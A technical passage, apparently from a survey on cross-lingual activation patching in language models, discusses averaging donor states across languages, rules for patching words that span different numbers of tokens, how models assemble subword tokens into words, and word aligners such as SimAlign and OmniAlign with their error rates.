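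$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

If concept and language are separable, the concept survives averaging in full, while the language parts are mixed and may partly cancel. An earlier version of *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?* (Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) predicted that the concept should then stand out at least as clearly as in a single prompt. If concept and language are entangled, the average is a blend of five different vectors that may not correspond to any concept. No procedure for a particular pair of languages fits this blend, so the probability of 书 should drop.

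Dumas and colleagues show in graphs that it went up, but they don't give a figure for the increase. They liken the average to a majority vote, in which the languages where the model has found the right concept reinforce each other.

As a control, they averaged over five German-to-Italian prompts that had the same final noun but different worked examples. This didn't raise the probability, so averaging over different examples can't explain the gain. They saw the same improvement from averaging over languages in Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B, Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, a model trained specifically to be multilingual.

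### Definitions from an averaged state

A translation test only measures the first token of the answer, so Dumas and colleagues also had the model define the donor noun. The recipient prompt contains example nouns with their definitions, such as "apple" and "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin", and ends with a new noun. They replaced the activations at that noun's last token, at all layers, with activations averaged over donor prompts in several languages, and let the model continue.

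They scored each definition by converting it into a vector with a sentence-similarity model and comparing that vector with the average vector of the BabelNet definitions. In Llama 2 7B, patched states produced definitions about as good as, or slightly better than, those from an ordinary prompt containing the donor noun. States averaged over languages did slightly better than states from a single donor. Donor states from definition prompts and translation prompts gave similar results, and the trends were the same in Aya 23 and Gemma 2 2B.

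The success of the translation donors is the most useful part of this result because it makes it less likely that the state contains only a prepared translation. An Italian first token, ready for output, would not help much in writing an English definition. The scores are coarser evidence because a definition of "magazine" would probably score fairly well for "book", although Dumas and colleagues give the similarity to definitions of other nouns for comparison.

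### What else could explain the increase

The two accounts are extremes, and the truth may lie between them. Suppose the state is

$$z_C + z_\ell + e_{C,\ell}$$

where $e_{C,\ell}$ is anything specific to this concept in this language, such as a second meaning of the German word. If the five $e$ terms are equally long and at right angles to each other, averaging cuts them to $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 45%, of their length. The average would then work better than a single donor even though every single state is partly entangled with its language. The control fits this account too, because averaging five German prompts leaves the German term as it was.

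The increase is even some evidence against complete separation. If the states for "book" differed only in a language part that later layers ignore, averaging them would not help. The experiment supports a large common component, but also suggests that individual languages deviate from it in ways that affect the output.

Qian and Scherrer found that averaging can help even without a shared concept. When they used last-token patches to switch translations into English, the mean donor did better than the matched donor from layer 20 onward. At layer 32, the mean donor gained 36.3 points and the matched donor gained 31.5. They suggest that the matched donor did worse because its own content interferes. In the noun experiment, 书 has to come from the donors, since the recipient prompt is about a lemon. But the improvement over a single donor could still come from removing interference.

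The choice of donor languages also causes a problem, because one of the five input languages is Chinese, the output language of the recipient prompt. The noun in the Chinese donor prompt is 书, which is the answer that the experiment measures. A fifth of the average therefore comes from a state at the answer, and the model may be able to copy it. Neither the single German donor nor the average over German prompts controls for this. Either leaving out the Chinese donor or comparing the average with the Chinese donor alone would control for it.

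It's also possible that the common component is English. Llama 2 was trained mostly on English text, so the states at "Buch", "libro" and 书 may all contain something close to the English word "book". Averaging over languages can't distinguish this from a representation that belongs to no language.

The nouns came from a list of 200 picturable words in Basic English, and such words tend to have direct translations. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simple concepts and none specific to one language, like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

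The template removes most of the difficulties of mapping positions between languages. In every language, the noun stands alone between quotation marks after a language label, so its left context has the same structure, there is no word order to match, and grammar doesn't change the noun's form. By contrast, in the Finnish version of the running example, "Ranskan pääkaupunki on", the word for France has the genitive ending -n. This ending may be a token of its own, in which case a word-final patch would land on it. Word-final patching therefore probably works less well in sentences than it does for quoted nouns.

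### The same patch during training

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, avoided some of these problems. They applied the averaged patch to 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM 1.7B, copies of the model saved at different stages of training. Their 256 noun pairs came from a set of human translations and include abstract and rare words such as "afterworld". They patched from layer 10 upwards, after finding that starting later than about layer 14 no longer worked reliably.

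They also scored the whole word instead of its first token. "Organ" and "organizer" may begin with the same token, and scoring only that token would count one as the other.

For every recipient prompt, they compared three kinds of donor:

| Donor | Languages of the donor prompts | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Average over other languages | All pairs of the other languages that the model handles, without English and without the recipient's two languages | Whether the recipient can use a concept from elsewhere |
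| English copy | English to English, so the model only repeats the word | Whether clean English states do better |
| Same pair | The same input and output language as the recipient | What the patch itself costs |

For a French-to-English recipient prompt, the first kind averages over 42 language pairs. The baseline is an unpatched translation of the donor noun in the recipient's language pair.

The average over other languages matched or beat the baseline for most language pairs, starting early in training. The donor words included neither the English nor the Russian answer, so the model can't have copied it. This makes the result stronger evidence than the experiment with the Chinese donor. Some copying is still possible for Chinese output, because Cantonese was among the donor languages and shares many written words with Mandarin.

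When the output was English, the English copy was the best donor at first. For Chinese and Russian output, it did no better than the average over other languages, and sometimes worse. If the shared representation were simply English, we would expect clean English states to have an advantage here. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because it sets one copying prompt against an average over dozens of translation prompts. In OLMo-2 7B, which was trained on an English corpus, English donors were generally stronger.

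The same-pair donor may be the most useful of the three controls. It involves no change of language, so a perfect patch would reproduce the ordinary translation of the donor noun. Patching matched the accuracy of ordinary translation in some cases and fell below it in others, particularly for languages with little training data. Körner and colleagues conclude that the patch doesn't completely overwrite the recipient's own noun. The patch therefore causes some of the failures between languages, and without this control those failures would make the languages look less aligned than they are. Zhou and colleagues measured the same kind of ceiling, which ranged from 76 to 98% across their five recipient languages.

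### Checking the apparent gains

Averaging raised accuracy above the baseline, but some of the gains did not reflect better translation. Körner and colleagues found this by having native speakers review the outputs. For example, the French word "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without a patch, the model translated it as "avocado", which counted as an error because the data set expected "attorney". With the averaged donor, it answered "attorney". Likewise, Spanish "mañana" changed from "morning" to "tomorrow". French "tour" had been copied into English unchanged, and became "tower" after the patch.

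In these cases the unpatched run has to interpret an ambiguous French word, while the patched run gets its concept from languages where the ambiguity may not exist. Spanish has "abogado" for the lawyer and "aguacate" for the avocado, so a single Spanish donor might have been enough. The same applies to difficult input languages. EuroLLM, whose training data contains no Swahili, largely fails to translate from it. When a Swahili prompt is patched with a noun from Spanish, Polish or Russian, the model no longer needs to understand the Swahili word, so any improvement over the baseline is due more to the donor languages than to averaging.

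This may also partly explain the increase that Dumas and colleagues found. Their majority vote would pick the meaning that most of the languages share, and their scoring accepts several synonyms per concept but not words for the wrong sense.

The check also showed that wrong patched outputs were more often close to the correct word than unrelated to it, e.g. "dress" for "skirt" or "drink" for "liquor". Exact-match scoring counts these as complete failures, although the averaged state clearly carried part of the meaning. Patching did worse on rare nouns. With French and Spanish input, it produced more wrong translations of the least frequent nouns than the ordinary prompts did, which supports the suspicion that common, picturable nouns are easier.

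### One word in two scripts

*RomanLens* (Saji, Husain et al., 2025) used the same patch to compare scripts. Hindi speakers can write the word for "sun" as सूरज or, in Latin letters, as "sooraj". The word and the language are the same but the tokens differ, so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of tokenization.

They used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B and 200 samples. The recipient prompt translates from Malayalam to Italian. The donor prompt translates from Hindi to Italian, with the Hindi in its own script in one condition and romanized in the other. They then repeated the comparison with averages over several Indian languages. For every starting layer, they measured the probability that the model gives the donor noun in Italian.

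The curves for the two scripts were almost the same, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence below 0.01 for both single donors and averages. Saji and colleagues conclude that the model represents concepts similarly in both scripts. This is encouraging for position maps because the patch worked from the last token of either सूरज or "sooraj", even though those tokens can be quite different pieces of the word.

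But the curves are averages over all samples, so they could coincide even if romanization helped with half of the nouns and hurt the other half. Italian is also the output language of both the donor and recipient prompts. By the end of the Hindi word, the model has processed five examples with Italian answers and may already have begun to compute the Italian noun. The patch could then carry part of a translation, along with the concept or instead of it. A donor prompt with another output language, as in the German-to-Italian and French-to-Chinese design, would rule this out.

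## Patching words that span several tokens

Saji and colleagues copied one state and overwrote one state, so they didn't have to consider how many tokens सूरज and "sooraj" have. The other tokens of the recipient noun kept their old states. Whether this spoils a patch depends on which tokens hold the word's meaning, and on what information later tokens can still get from the unpatched ones.

In general, the researcher has to write a donor word of $m$ tokens into a recipient word of $n$ tokens. $m$ and $n$ can differ even when both words are the same English word. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* that the Llama 2 tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four.

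For an example between languages, take the German donor prompt "Die Hauptstadt von Italien ist" and the Turkish recipient prompt "Fransa'nın başkenti" ("the capital of France"), which the model should continue with "Paris". Suppose the tokenizer splits "Italien" into "Ital" and "ien", and "Fransa'nın" into "Fran", "sa", an apostrophe and "nın", the ending that means "of". The donor word then has $m = 2$ tokens and the recipient word has $n = 4$. A successful patch changes the answer from "Paris" to "Roma".

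### Fitting two tokens into four

Let $d_1, \dots, d_m$ be the states of the donor word at one layer, and $r_1, \dots, r_n$ the states of the recipient word at the same layer. Word-final patching copies last to last:

$$r_n \leftarrow d_m$$

Mean pooling first averages the donor states. The researcher then copies the average either to the last recipient token or to every recipient token:

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i, \qquad r_n \leftarrow \bar d \quad\text{or}\quad r_k \leftarrow \bar d \ \text{ for } k = 1, \dots, n$$

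Pairing from the right matches the last tokens, then the second-last tokens, until the shorter word runs out:

$$r_{n-k} \leftarrow d_{m-k} \qquad \text{for } k = 0, \dots, \min(m,n)-1$$

Repetition stretches the donor word until it fills the recipient word. The brackets mean rounding up:

$$r_k \leftarrow d_{\lceil km/n \rceil} \qquad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, n$$

The last rule, linear interpolation between anchors, comes from an experiment that doesn't involve a second language. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, patched between prompts that offer a choice of rewards with different sizes and delays. The amounts and dates take different numbers of tokens, so the two prompts drift out of step. The researchers fixed the positions of the headings that every prompt contains, such as TASK and CONSTRAINT,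 and of the option labels, amounts and times. Between two neighbouring anchors $a$ and $b$, a donor position $p$ goes to the recipient position

$$q = a_R + \frac{p - a_D}{b_D - a_D}\,(b_R - a_R)$$

For example, if the anchors are at 20 and 30 in the donor and at 22 and 37 in the recipient, donor position 26 goes to position 31.

To use this formula on a single word, one can take its first and last tokens as the anchors. "Ital" then goes to "Fran" and "ien" to "nın", and the two tokens in between receive nothing. Running the formula backwards, from each recipient token to a donor position, fills the gap. The second and third tokens get the donor positions 1.33 and 1.67, which round to 1 and 2, so the result is the same as repetition. (If the donor word has only one token, the forward formula divides by zero.)

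The table shows what each rule writes into the Turkish word. A dash means that the old state stays.

| Rule | Fran | sa | ' | nın |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last to last | – | – | – | $d_2$ |
| Mean to the last token | – | – | – | $\bar d$ |
| Mean to every token | $\bar d$ | $\bar d$ | $\bar d$ | $\bar d$ |
| Pairing from the right | – | – | $d_1$ | $d_2$ |
| Repetition | $d_1$ | $d_1$ | $d_2$ | $d_2$ |
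| Interpolation, donor to recipient | $d_1$ | – | – | $d_2$ |

Pairing from the right puts the state of "Ital" on an apostrophe here. There is no reason for the second-last piece of a German word to correspond to the second-last piece of a Turkish one, since the tokenizer splits both words according to which strings were frequent in its training data. Interpolation similarly assumes, over longer stretches, that the content between two anchors comes in the same order and at the same pace in both prompts. That is plausible for two copies of one English form, but it is false for these German and Turkish prompts, where "capital" and the country come in opposite orders.

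### What averaging does to a vector

Averaging the donor states of a single word's tokens shortens the result, an effect Qian and Scherrer corrected for in their mean donors. If $m$ donor states have the same length and are at right angles to each other, their average has that length divided by $\sqrt{m}$. Two such states of length 10 average to length 7.07, and four average to length 5. States in a real model usually share a common direction, so their average shrinks less. At a cosine similarity of 0.5, two states of length 10 average to length 8.66.

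Most current models rescale each state to a standard length before an attention or MLP block processes it, so the short vector isn't a weaker input at first. But the model adds the block's output to the unrescaled vector, and the same update turns a shorter vector more. An update of length 3 at right angles to the patched state turns a vector of length 10 by about 17 degrees, but a vector of length 7.07 by about 23. If enough of these turns add up, the answer stays "Paris", and the researcher records a null result for a state that could have changed the Turkish run's answer at full length. Words with more tokens lose more length, so a Finnish donor could fail where an English donor succeeds.

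Qian and Scherrer rescale their mean donors, which restores the length but not the direction. If "ien" contains everything about Italy and "Ital" contains nothing useful, averaging halves the useful vector. Rescaling the average to length 10 brings the useful part up to 7.07, but the part from "Ital" is then equally large. A simple control is to replace the states of "Fransa'nın" with their own average in an otherwise normal Turkish run. If the model then stops answering "Paris", averaging does damage even without a change of language.

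Zhou and colleagues average over words when they compare models, but they patch only the last subword. This is sensible because their similarity measure (centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which is 1 when two sets of vectors have the same arrangement) doesn't change if all vectors shrink by the same factor, though it can change if four-token words shrink more than one-token words. Averaged over 36 language pairs, the similarity was 0.36 for translated words and 0.03 after shuffling. For averages over whole sentences, the scores were 0.70 and 0.15, and they rose to 0.76 and 0.18 when later tokens were given more weight. This rise is weak evidence that later positions carry more information in models that process text from left to right, since it concerns sentences, not single words.

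### How a model puts a word together

Patching the last token of a name goes back to work on GPT-2 XL, an English model with 1.5 billion parameters. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) took 1,000 facts, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle, and added random noise to the vectors of every token in the subject's name. This lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one state at a time to its undamaged value. Restoring the last token of the name at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. When they restored single components at that position, MLP blocks recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6.

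It makes sense that the last token is special, because it is the first position where the model has access to the whole name. At "Space", the next token could still be "Needle" or "Station". *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reported that attention in the earliest layers of GPT-J also mattered at this position, probably because the model was recognising the name as one chunk.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took the state at a word's last token and inserted it into a prompt for repeating a word. With states from layers 5 to 7, Llama 2 7B reproduced all tokens of the original word in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, it failed with states from every layer. Patching from last token to last token may therefore copy a state that doesn't contain a usable word, although a word can also fail this test because the model is bad at repeating from an unfamiliar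 input vector.

The second-last token is not a good substitute for the last. Kaplan and colleagues shuffled subwords to make nonsense words and trained a classifier to tell them from real words. The classifier reached 89% accuracy from the last token but only 61% from the second-last token, in words of three tokens or more.

They also tested Llama 2 7B on a version of the capital task. It completed the English prompt correctly for 95% of countries when each country's name was one token, and for 88% when the same names were split into two. Removing the few MLP updates that promote the country's name lowered accuracy on the split names to 41%, while removing the same number of random updates lowered it to 74%. The model therefore does much of its processing of a name like "France" while combining the name's tokens, and changing the tokenization alone lowers its accuracy.

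Feucht and colleagues trained linear classifiers on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to recover the current token and its neighbours from a single state. At the last token of a name, this information became hard to recover within the first few layers, but this didn't happen at the name's earlier tokens. The effect appeared in 5,063 factual prompts for Llama 2 and in 80,606 ordinary multi-token words from Wikipedia. Feucht and colleagues call it token erasure and interpret it as a sign that the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole. The information may still survive in a form that a linear classifier can't detect.

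Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, have since narrowed down the layers and components. They split English words that are normally one token into pieces and ran them through Llama 2 7B. Only some splits work. The state at the end of "po" + "or" becomes very similar to that of "poor" (a cosine similarity of 0.91 near the end of the network), while "err" + "or" reaches only 0.48 with "error".

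They then patched from runs that worked into runs that failed. When the two words shared their second piece, copying layer 1's attention output (counting from 0) at the last position closed 53% of the gap between the failed and the successful run. When the words shared their first piece, the same patch closed only 1%, while copying layer 1's MLP output closed 53%. Attention thus brings a signal from the first piece to the last, and the MLP block combines it with what is already there.

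Information from longer words takes more layers to reach the last token. Patching the last token's full state closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-token words and by layer 6 for six-token words. The middle tokens pass information along. When Busigin and Pinter corrupted all of them at layer 2, the similarity at the last token fell by 9% for three-token words and by 21% for five-token words. They found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested. For two-token words, models with rotary encoding needed one to five layers, and models with learned position vectors needed five to ten.

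The number of tokens therefore affects which layers a researcher can compare. At layer 3, "ien" may already contain enough information for later layers to recover "Italien", while "nın" may not yet contain enough for "Fransa'nın". A single-layer patch from Turkish would then start to work at a later layer than one from German, and it would look as if the model needed more layers to reach the same concept in Turkish. This assumes that ordinary multi-token words behave like one-token words that have been forcibly split, which Busigin and Pinter couldn't test because their measure needs a one-token version of each word.

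The hidden state at the last token of a name also carries information from the words to its left. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) patches the final token of a subject between two prompts that differ only in the time they ask about. The patch shifts the output toward the answer that was valid at the time given in the donor prompt. Copying this state into a prompt in another language would therefore transfer some information about the date along with the name.

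### Tests beyond English

The studies of word assembly all rely on English, apart from one application by Kaplan and colleagues. They added whole Arabic words to Llama 2's vocabulary, using vectors derived from the state at each word's last token. The model then predicted the new words correctly in 40.2% of cases, compared with 11.7% when each vector was the average of the embeddings of the word's pieces. This favours the last token, but the averaged embeddings came from before the first layer. Averaging states from layer 6, after attention has mixed the pieces, might work much better.

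*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* repeats the noise experiment of Meng and colleagues in several languages, restoring attention or MLP outputs over a window of neighbouring layers. In EuroLLM 9B, the early MLP blocks at the last subject token had a strong effect, and the pattern was very similar across the languages tested, including Turkish and Korean. In mT5, the first subject token was almost as important as the last, as one would expect from a bidirectional encoder, where the first token can attend to the rest of the name. XGLM, the third model, had no strong early MLP effect at the last subject token, even in English. A researcher who patches XGLM at that token because it worked in GPT-2 might therefore get a null result unrelated to the change of language.

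*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) traced facts about cities in four larger models, Aya 23 35B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Gemma 2 27B. The subject mattered in the middle layers, at similar depths in each language. The paper reports this result for the "subject token(s)" together, so it supports patching somewhere in the name but doesn't show which token to choose.

### When the last subword is an ending

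An English word is usually a single token, so its last subword is the whole word. Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021), in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, counted how often XLM-RoBERTa's tokenizer splits words in nine languages. The tokenizer split 16.9% of English words, 53.0% of Finnish words and 67.3% of Korean words. In languages that mark grammar at the end of words, the last subword of a split word is often a grammatical ending.

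They then compared nine ways of turning the subword vectors of a word into one vector. They used two multilingual models of the time, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, both of which process text in both directions, and trained small classifiers on the states at layer 6. The accuracies in per cent for three grammatical tasks were:

| Task | Model | First subword | Last subword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case of Finnish nouns | mBERT | 33.0 | 90.7 |
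| Case of Finnish nouns | XLM-RoBERTa | 49.6 | 94.4 |
| Gender of Czech adjectives | mBERT | 41.5 | 77.1 |
| Gender of Czech adjectives | XLM-RoBERTa | 41.6 | 73.5 |
| Case of Arabic nouns | mBERT | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Case of Arabic nouns | XLM-RoBERTa | 77.1 | 74.5 |

This is limited support for word-final patching because the tasks test grammar. The last subword of a Finnish noun does well because it contains the case ending. Recognising names of people and places is closer to what a patch of "France" needs, and for that task the choice between first and last subword made little difference except in the lowest layers. Arabic is an exception even for grammar, perhaps because modern Arabic often drops the case ending. The preceding word is then the better clue, and the first subword is next to it.

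In "Fransa'nın", last-to-last patching puts the state of "ien" on the genitive ending. This can go wrong because it removes the information that the noun is genitive, which links it to "başkenti". It can also go wrong when the Turkish word is the donor, because the state at "nın" may mostly encode the genitive ending and the expectation of another noun, with little about the country. A failed patch from Turkish into German would then look like evidence that the model stores countries differently in the two languages.

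A patch within Turkish can check whether information about the country has reached the last token of the word. "Fransa'nın" and "İtalya'nın" both end in the token "nın", so their states there can differ only through what attention has brought from earlier tokens. If copying the state at "nın" from "İtalya'nın" to "Fransa'nın" changes the answer from "Paris" to "Roma", the information has reached that token. The first layer where this works is the earliest one worth patching between languages.

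A short ending token can fail to represent the whole word. Busigin and Pinter forced two splits of "advanced". After "ad" + "vanced", the model continued much as it does after the whole word. After "advance" + "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began a new word such as "draft". Real Turkish endings are common in training data and "advance" + "d" is rare, so a model probably handles the Turkish endings better. How much better probably depends on how much Turkish it was trained on.

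Moving the patch to "sa", the end of the stem in "Fransa'nın" ("of France"), avoids the ending but leaves "nın" unpatched, along with any information about France it already carries. It's safer to rewrite the prompt so that the noun has no ending, for example "Ülke: Fransa. Başkent:" ("Country: France. Capital:"). Turkish marks the boundary in names with an apostrophe, but Finnish "Ranskan" ("of France") has no such mark, and a tokenizer may cut it into "Rans" and "kan", leaving no token boundary between the stem and the ending. Some Finnish stems also change before an ending, as when "kaupunki" ("city") becomes "kaupungin" ("of the city").

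The same question arises when particles are written as part of a noun. Korean writes 프랑스의 ("of France") without a space before the particle 의, so a script that takes the last token before the next space will pick the particle. Arabic attaches "and" to the front of the next word, so the first-token rule would pick the wrong token, but the last token is still part of the noun.

Japanese has no spaces between words, so the researcher needs a separate program to find where a word such as フランス ends, and that program's boundaries may not match the tokenizer's. A single token may join の to a neighbouring noun, and then no patch can overwrite one without the other. XLM-RoBERTa also placed a separate start marker before 92.9% of the Japanese words that Ács and colleagues counted, so the "first subword" was usually just the marker.

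The smallest tokens are single bytes. Each of the four characters in フランス takes three bytes in UTF-8, so a tokenizer that had to fall back on bytes would split the word into twelve tokens. The last token would be the third byte of ス, which many other characters also contain. The model would have to assemble the characters before the word, and by analogy with the results for longer words, this should take additional layers. A patch at the word's last token in an early layer would then copy only part of a character. For scripts where this is common, researchers should print the tokens of every patched word rather than rely on word positions alone.

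### What stays behind in the other subwords

Suppose the patch has put a good representation of Italy on "nın". "Fran" and "sa" still have their old states, so the prompt now contains a mixture of two countries, and "başkenti" can attend to both. Körner and colleagues concluded that their patch doesn't completely overwrite the recipient's noun, and leftover subwords are one possible reason.

The same donor state could get a different share of attention depending on how many tokens the country's name has and how many of them are overwritten. Suppose a later token gives equal attention to each token of the name, and gives the rest of the prompt as much attention as four such tokens. If the name is a single token, the patched Italian state gets $1/5$ of the attention, or 20%. If the name has four tokens and the researcher overwrites only the last, the Italian state gets $1/8$, or 12.5%, and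 the remaining French pieces together get 37.5%. If the researcher copies the Italian state to all four tokens, the copies together get 50%.

In practice, attention isn't equal across tokens, and not all the leftover tokens indicate France. Kaplan and colleagues found that the second token of a two-token word attends strongly to the first in the first two or three layers, and that this attention then falls by up to about 90%. This suggests a patch above these layers is fairly unlikely to be undone at its own position. But "başkenti" may still attend to "Fran" in later layers. Feucht and colleagues found no erasure at the earlier tokens of a name, so the information there remains available to later words.

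The results of Meng and colleagues don't settle the matter either. When they restored only the last token of the name, the other tokens contained random noise. In a cross-language patch, the other tokens contain a different country, whose capital is a competing answer. Restoring the last token recovered half of the lost probability in the noise experiment, but it might not work as well when the competing country is France.

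If "France" is one token in English and four in Turkish, a last-to-last patch replaces the whole word in English but leaves the first three tokens unpatched in Turkish. Patches into English could then succeed more often than patches into Turkish even if both languages used identical representations.

Overwriting every token removes the leftover pieces, but the model then processes something like "Italy Italy Italy Italy", which rarely appears in training data, and attends to the donor more than it would in a normal sentence. If the donor's tokens are repeated, half of the copies come from "Ital", which the model processed before it had the whole name. The researcher can also overwrite only the last token and block later tokens from attending to the remaining pieces. The unpatched baseline needs the same block, because blocking attention to "Fran" and "sa" may itself lower accuracy. For comparisons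 within each language, the researcher can instead add up the effects over all tokens of the word.

Researchers can test these rules within one language before patching between languages. In the Turkish prompt, they can patch two-token country names into four-token slots, using each rule in turn, and count how often the predicted capital changes. Because the donor and recipient are both Turkish, any failures are due to the mismatch in token counts.

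## Finding the corresponding word when word order differs

The rules for fitting one span into another assume that the researcher knows which words correspond, as "Italien" and "Fransa'nın" do. These pairs are easy to see in a short template, but for thousands of translated news sentences a program has to find them, and its mistakes affect the patching results. Even with no mistakes, word order remains a problem because two corresponding words can come after different parts of the sentence.

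### From word links to token positions

Word alignment links the words of a sentence to the corresponding words of its translation. For "The capital of France is" and フランスの首都は, reasonable links are France–フランス, capital–首都 and of–の. "The", "is" and the particle は get no link, which is normal, since many languages have no articles and English has no topic particle. A word can also have several links. Finnish "Ranskan" corresponds to both "of" and "France". German "fängt … an" corresponds to the single word "begins", but other words can stand between its two parts. A researcher who patches everything from "fängt" to "an" also overwrites the activations at those words.

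The links refer to words, but patching requires token positions in the model under study, so the researcher uses character offsets to convert one to the other. Counting from 0, "France" occupies characters 15 to 20 of the English prompt, and フランス occupies characters 0 to 3 of the Japanese one. Most tokenizers can report which characters each token covers. In each language, the researcher selects the span of tokens that overlap the word, then applies one of the rules for spans of unequal length.

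Small errors at this step can ruin an experiment without warning. Many tokenizers attach the preceding space to a word, so the token for "France" starts one character before the word itself, and a script that looks for a token with exactly the word's character range will miss it. If the aligner removes double spaces or accents, its offsets may no longer fit the original text. A start token added before the prompt shifts every position by one. In each case the script patches a neighbouring word, or nothing, and the result looks like a failure to transfer between languages.

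### SimAlign on a small example

Jalili Sabet, Dufter and colleagues (2020) presented *SimAlign*, an aligner that needs no translated text for training. It runs each sentence through a multilingual model and links the words whose vectors are most similar. They tested mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa and took the vectors from layer 8, which gave the best alignments. They attribute this to earlier layers containing too little context and the last layers being too specialised in filling in missing words.

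The first step produces one vector for each subword. The second compares every English vector $a$ with every Japanese vector $b$ by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Suppose the tokenizer splits フランス into フラ and ンス, and vectors have only two numbers. If "France" is (4, 3) and ンス is (5, 12), their product is 20 + 36 = 56 and their lengths are 5 and 13, so the similarity is 56/65, or 0.86. The other numbers in this matrix are also invented:

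| | フラ | ンス | の | 首都 | は |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| capital | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.40 | **0.81** | 0.37 |
| of | 0.39 | 0.43 | **0.66** | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| France | 0.74 | **0.86** | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| is | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.40 | **0.52** |

The simplest version of SimAlign, Argmax, keeps a pair only if each member is the other's best match. The bold cells are the highest in both their row and their column. "The" is most similar to は, but は is more similar to "is", so "The" gets no link. フラ gets none either, because "France" is more similar to ンス.

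In the last step, two words count as linked if any of their subwords are linked. ンス is part of フランス, so "France" is linked to the whole word. The researcher can then patch whichever of its tokens the span rule selects, including フラ.

The method ignores position, so the reversed order of "capital" and the country doesn't affect the matching. But the link between "is" and は is doubtful, since は is a topic marker, not a verb. SimAlign can optionally remove links from words that are about equally similar to every word in the other sentence, which is nearly true of "is" here. In the tests, this usually made the remaining links more reliable but also removed some correct ones.

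Two other versions find more links. Itermax searches again after the first round, setting the similarity to zero where both words already have a link and multiplying it by 0.9 where only one does. In the example, this adds a correct link from "France" to フラ and a wrong one from "The" to は. Match finds the set of one-to-one pairs with the highest total similarity. It must pair all five subwords on each side, so it links "The" to フラ, and after the last step "The" counts as a translation of フランス.

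On English and German with mBERT, 92% of Argmax's links were correct, and it found 69% of the links that human annotators considered certain. Itermax found 77% of those, but only 85% of its links were correct. A patching experiment doesn't need links for most words, but each wrong link puts a state in the wrong place. Argmax is therefore the natural choice, although the links it misses cause a different problem.

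### Error rates by language pair

Older aligners such as GIZA++, FastAlign and eflomal use no multilingual model. They learn which words tend to occur together from a large collection of translated sentences, and they usually favor links between words at similar relative positions. Jalili Sabet and colleagues show a German sentence in which eflomal linked "hat" ("has") to "time" because the two words have about the same relative position. When they added a preference for similar positions to SimAlign with mBERT, its F1 score for Hindi, which combines correctness and completeness, fell from 0.54 to 0.41. An assumption about position can therefore fail when word order differs between languages, which is when a researcher most needs an aligner.

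Newer tools train a multilingual model further to match words across languages. Awesome-align makes the vectors of translated words more similar, then keeps the pairs whose match score exceeds a threshold in both directions. BinaryAlign trains a separate model for each language pair on word links that people marked by hand.

The usual measure is the alignment error rate. Annotators mark some links as sure ($S$) and a larger set, which includes the sure ones, as possible ($P$). If $A$ is the set of links from the aligner, then

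$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

Suppose annotators mark France–フランス and capital–首都 as sure links and of–の as a possible link. Argmax found all three and added is–は. Its error rate is $1 - (2+3)/(4+2)$, or 17%, even though it linked both words that a patch would use.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniAlign*, compared their own aligner with others. These are error rates in per cent for translations to or from English:

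| Language | GIZA++ | SimAlign | Awesome-align | BinaryAlign | OmniAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 5.9 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| German | 20.6 | 16.6 | 13.3 | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Spanish | – | 14.2 | 12.0 | – | 10.7 |
| Russian | – | 15.4 | 13.5 | – | 12.1 |
| Chinese | 35.1 | 21.6 | 13.3 | 4.8 | 8.5 |
| Romanian | 26.4 | 22.3 | 18.7 | 7.4 | 16.7 |
| Japanese | 48.0 | 46.6 | 37.4 | 14.3 | 29.6 |

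Japanese is the hardest language for every method. A researcher who uses SimAlign for both French and Japanese will patch many more wrong words in Japanese, so the model will seem to share less between Japanese and English than it does.

The rows are not strictly comparable, because annotators worked to different standards. The French data that Jalili Sabet and colleagues describe has 4,038 sure links and another 13,400 possible ones, while the German data has 9,612 sure links and another 921 possible ones. An aligner is not penalized for proposing a possible link, so the French test is more lenient. The overall rate also includes many words that nobody would patch. For English and German, mBERT's F1 score was 0.87 for nouns, 0.75 for prepositions and 0.69 for verbs.

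BinaryAlign's low error rates depend on short inputs. When Yang and colleagues joined five Chinese–English test sentences into one text, BinaryAlign's error rate rose from 4.8% to 22.8%, while OmniAlign's barely changed. This matters for reading tests such as Belebele, where the prompt includes a whole passage. OmniAlign also worked on languages for which it had no hand-labelled training data, with error rates from 4.5% for Dutch to 19.1% for Hungarian.

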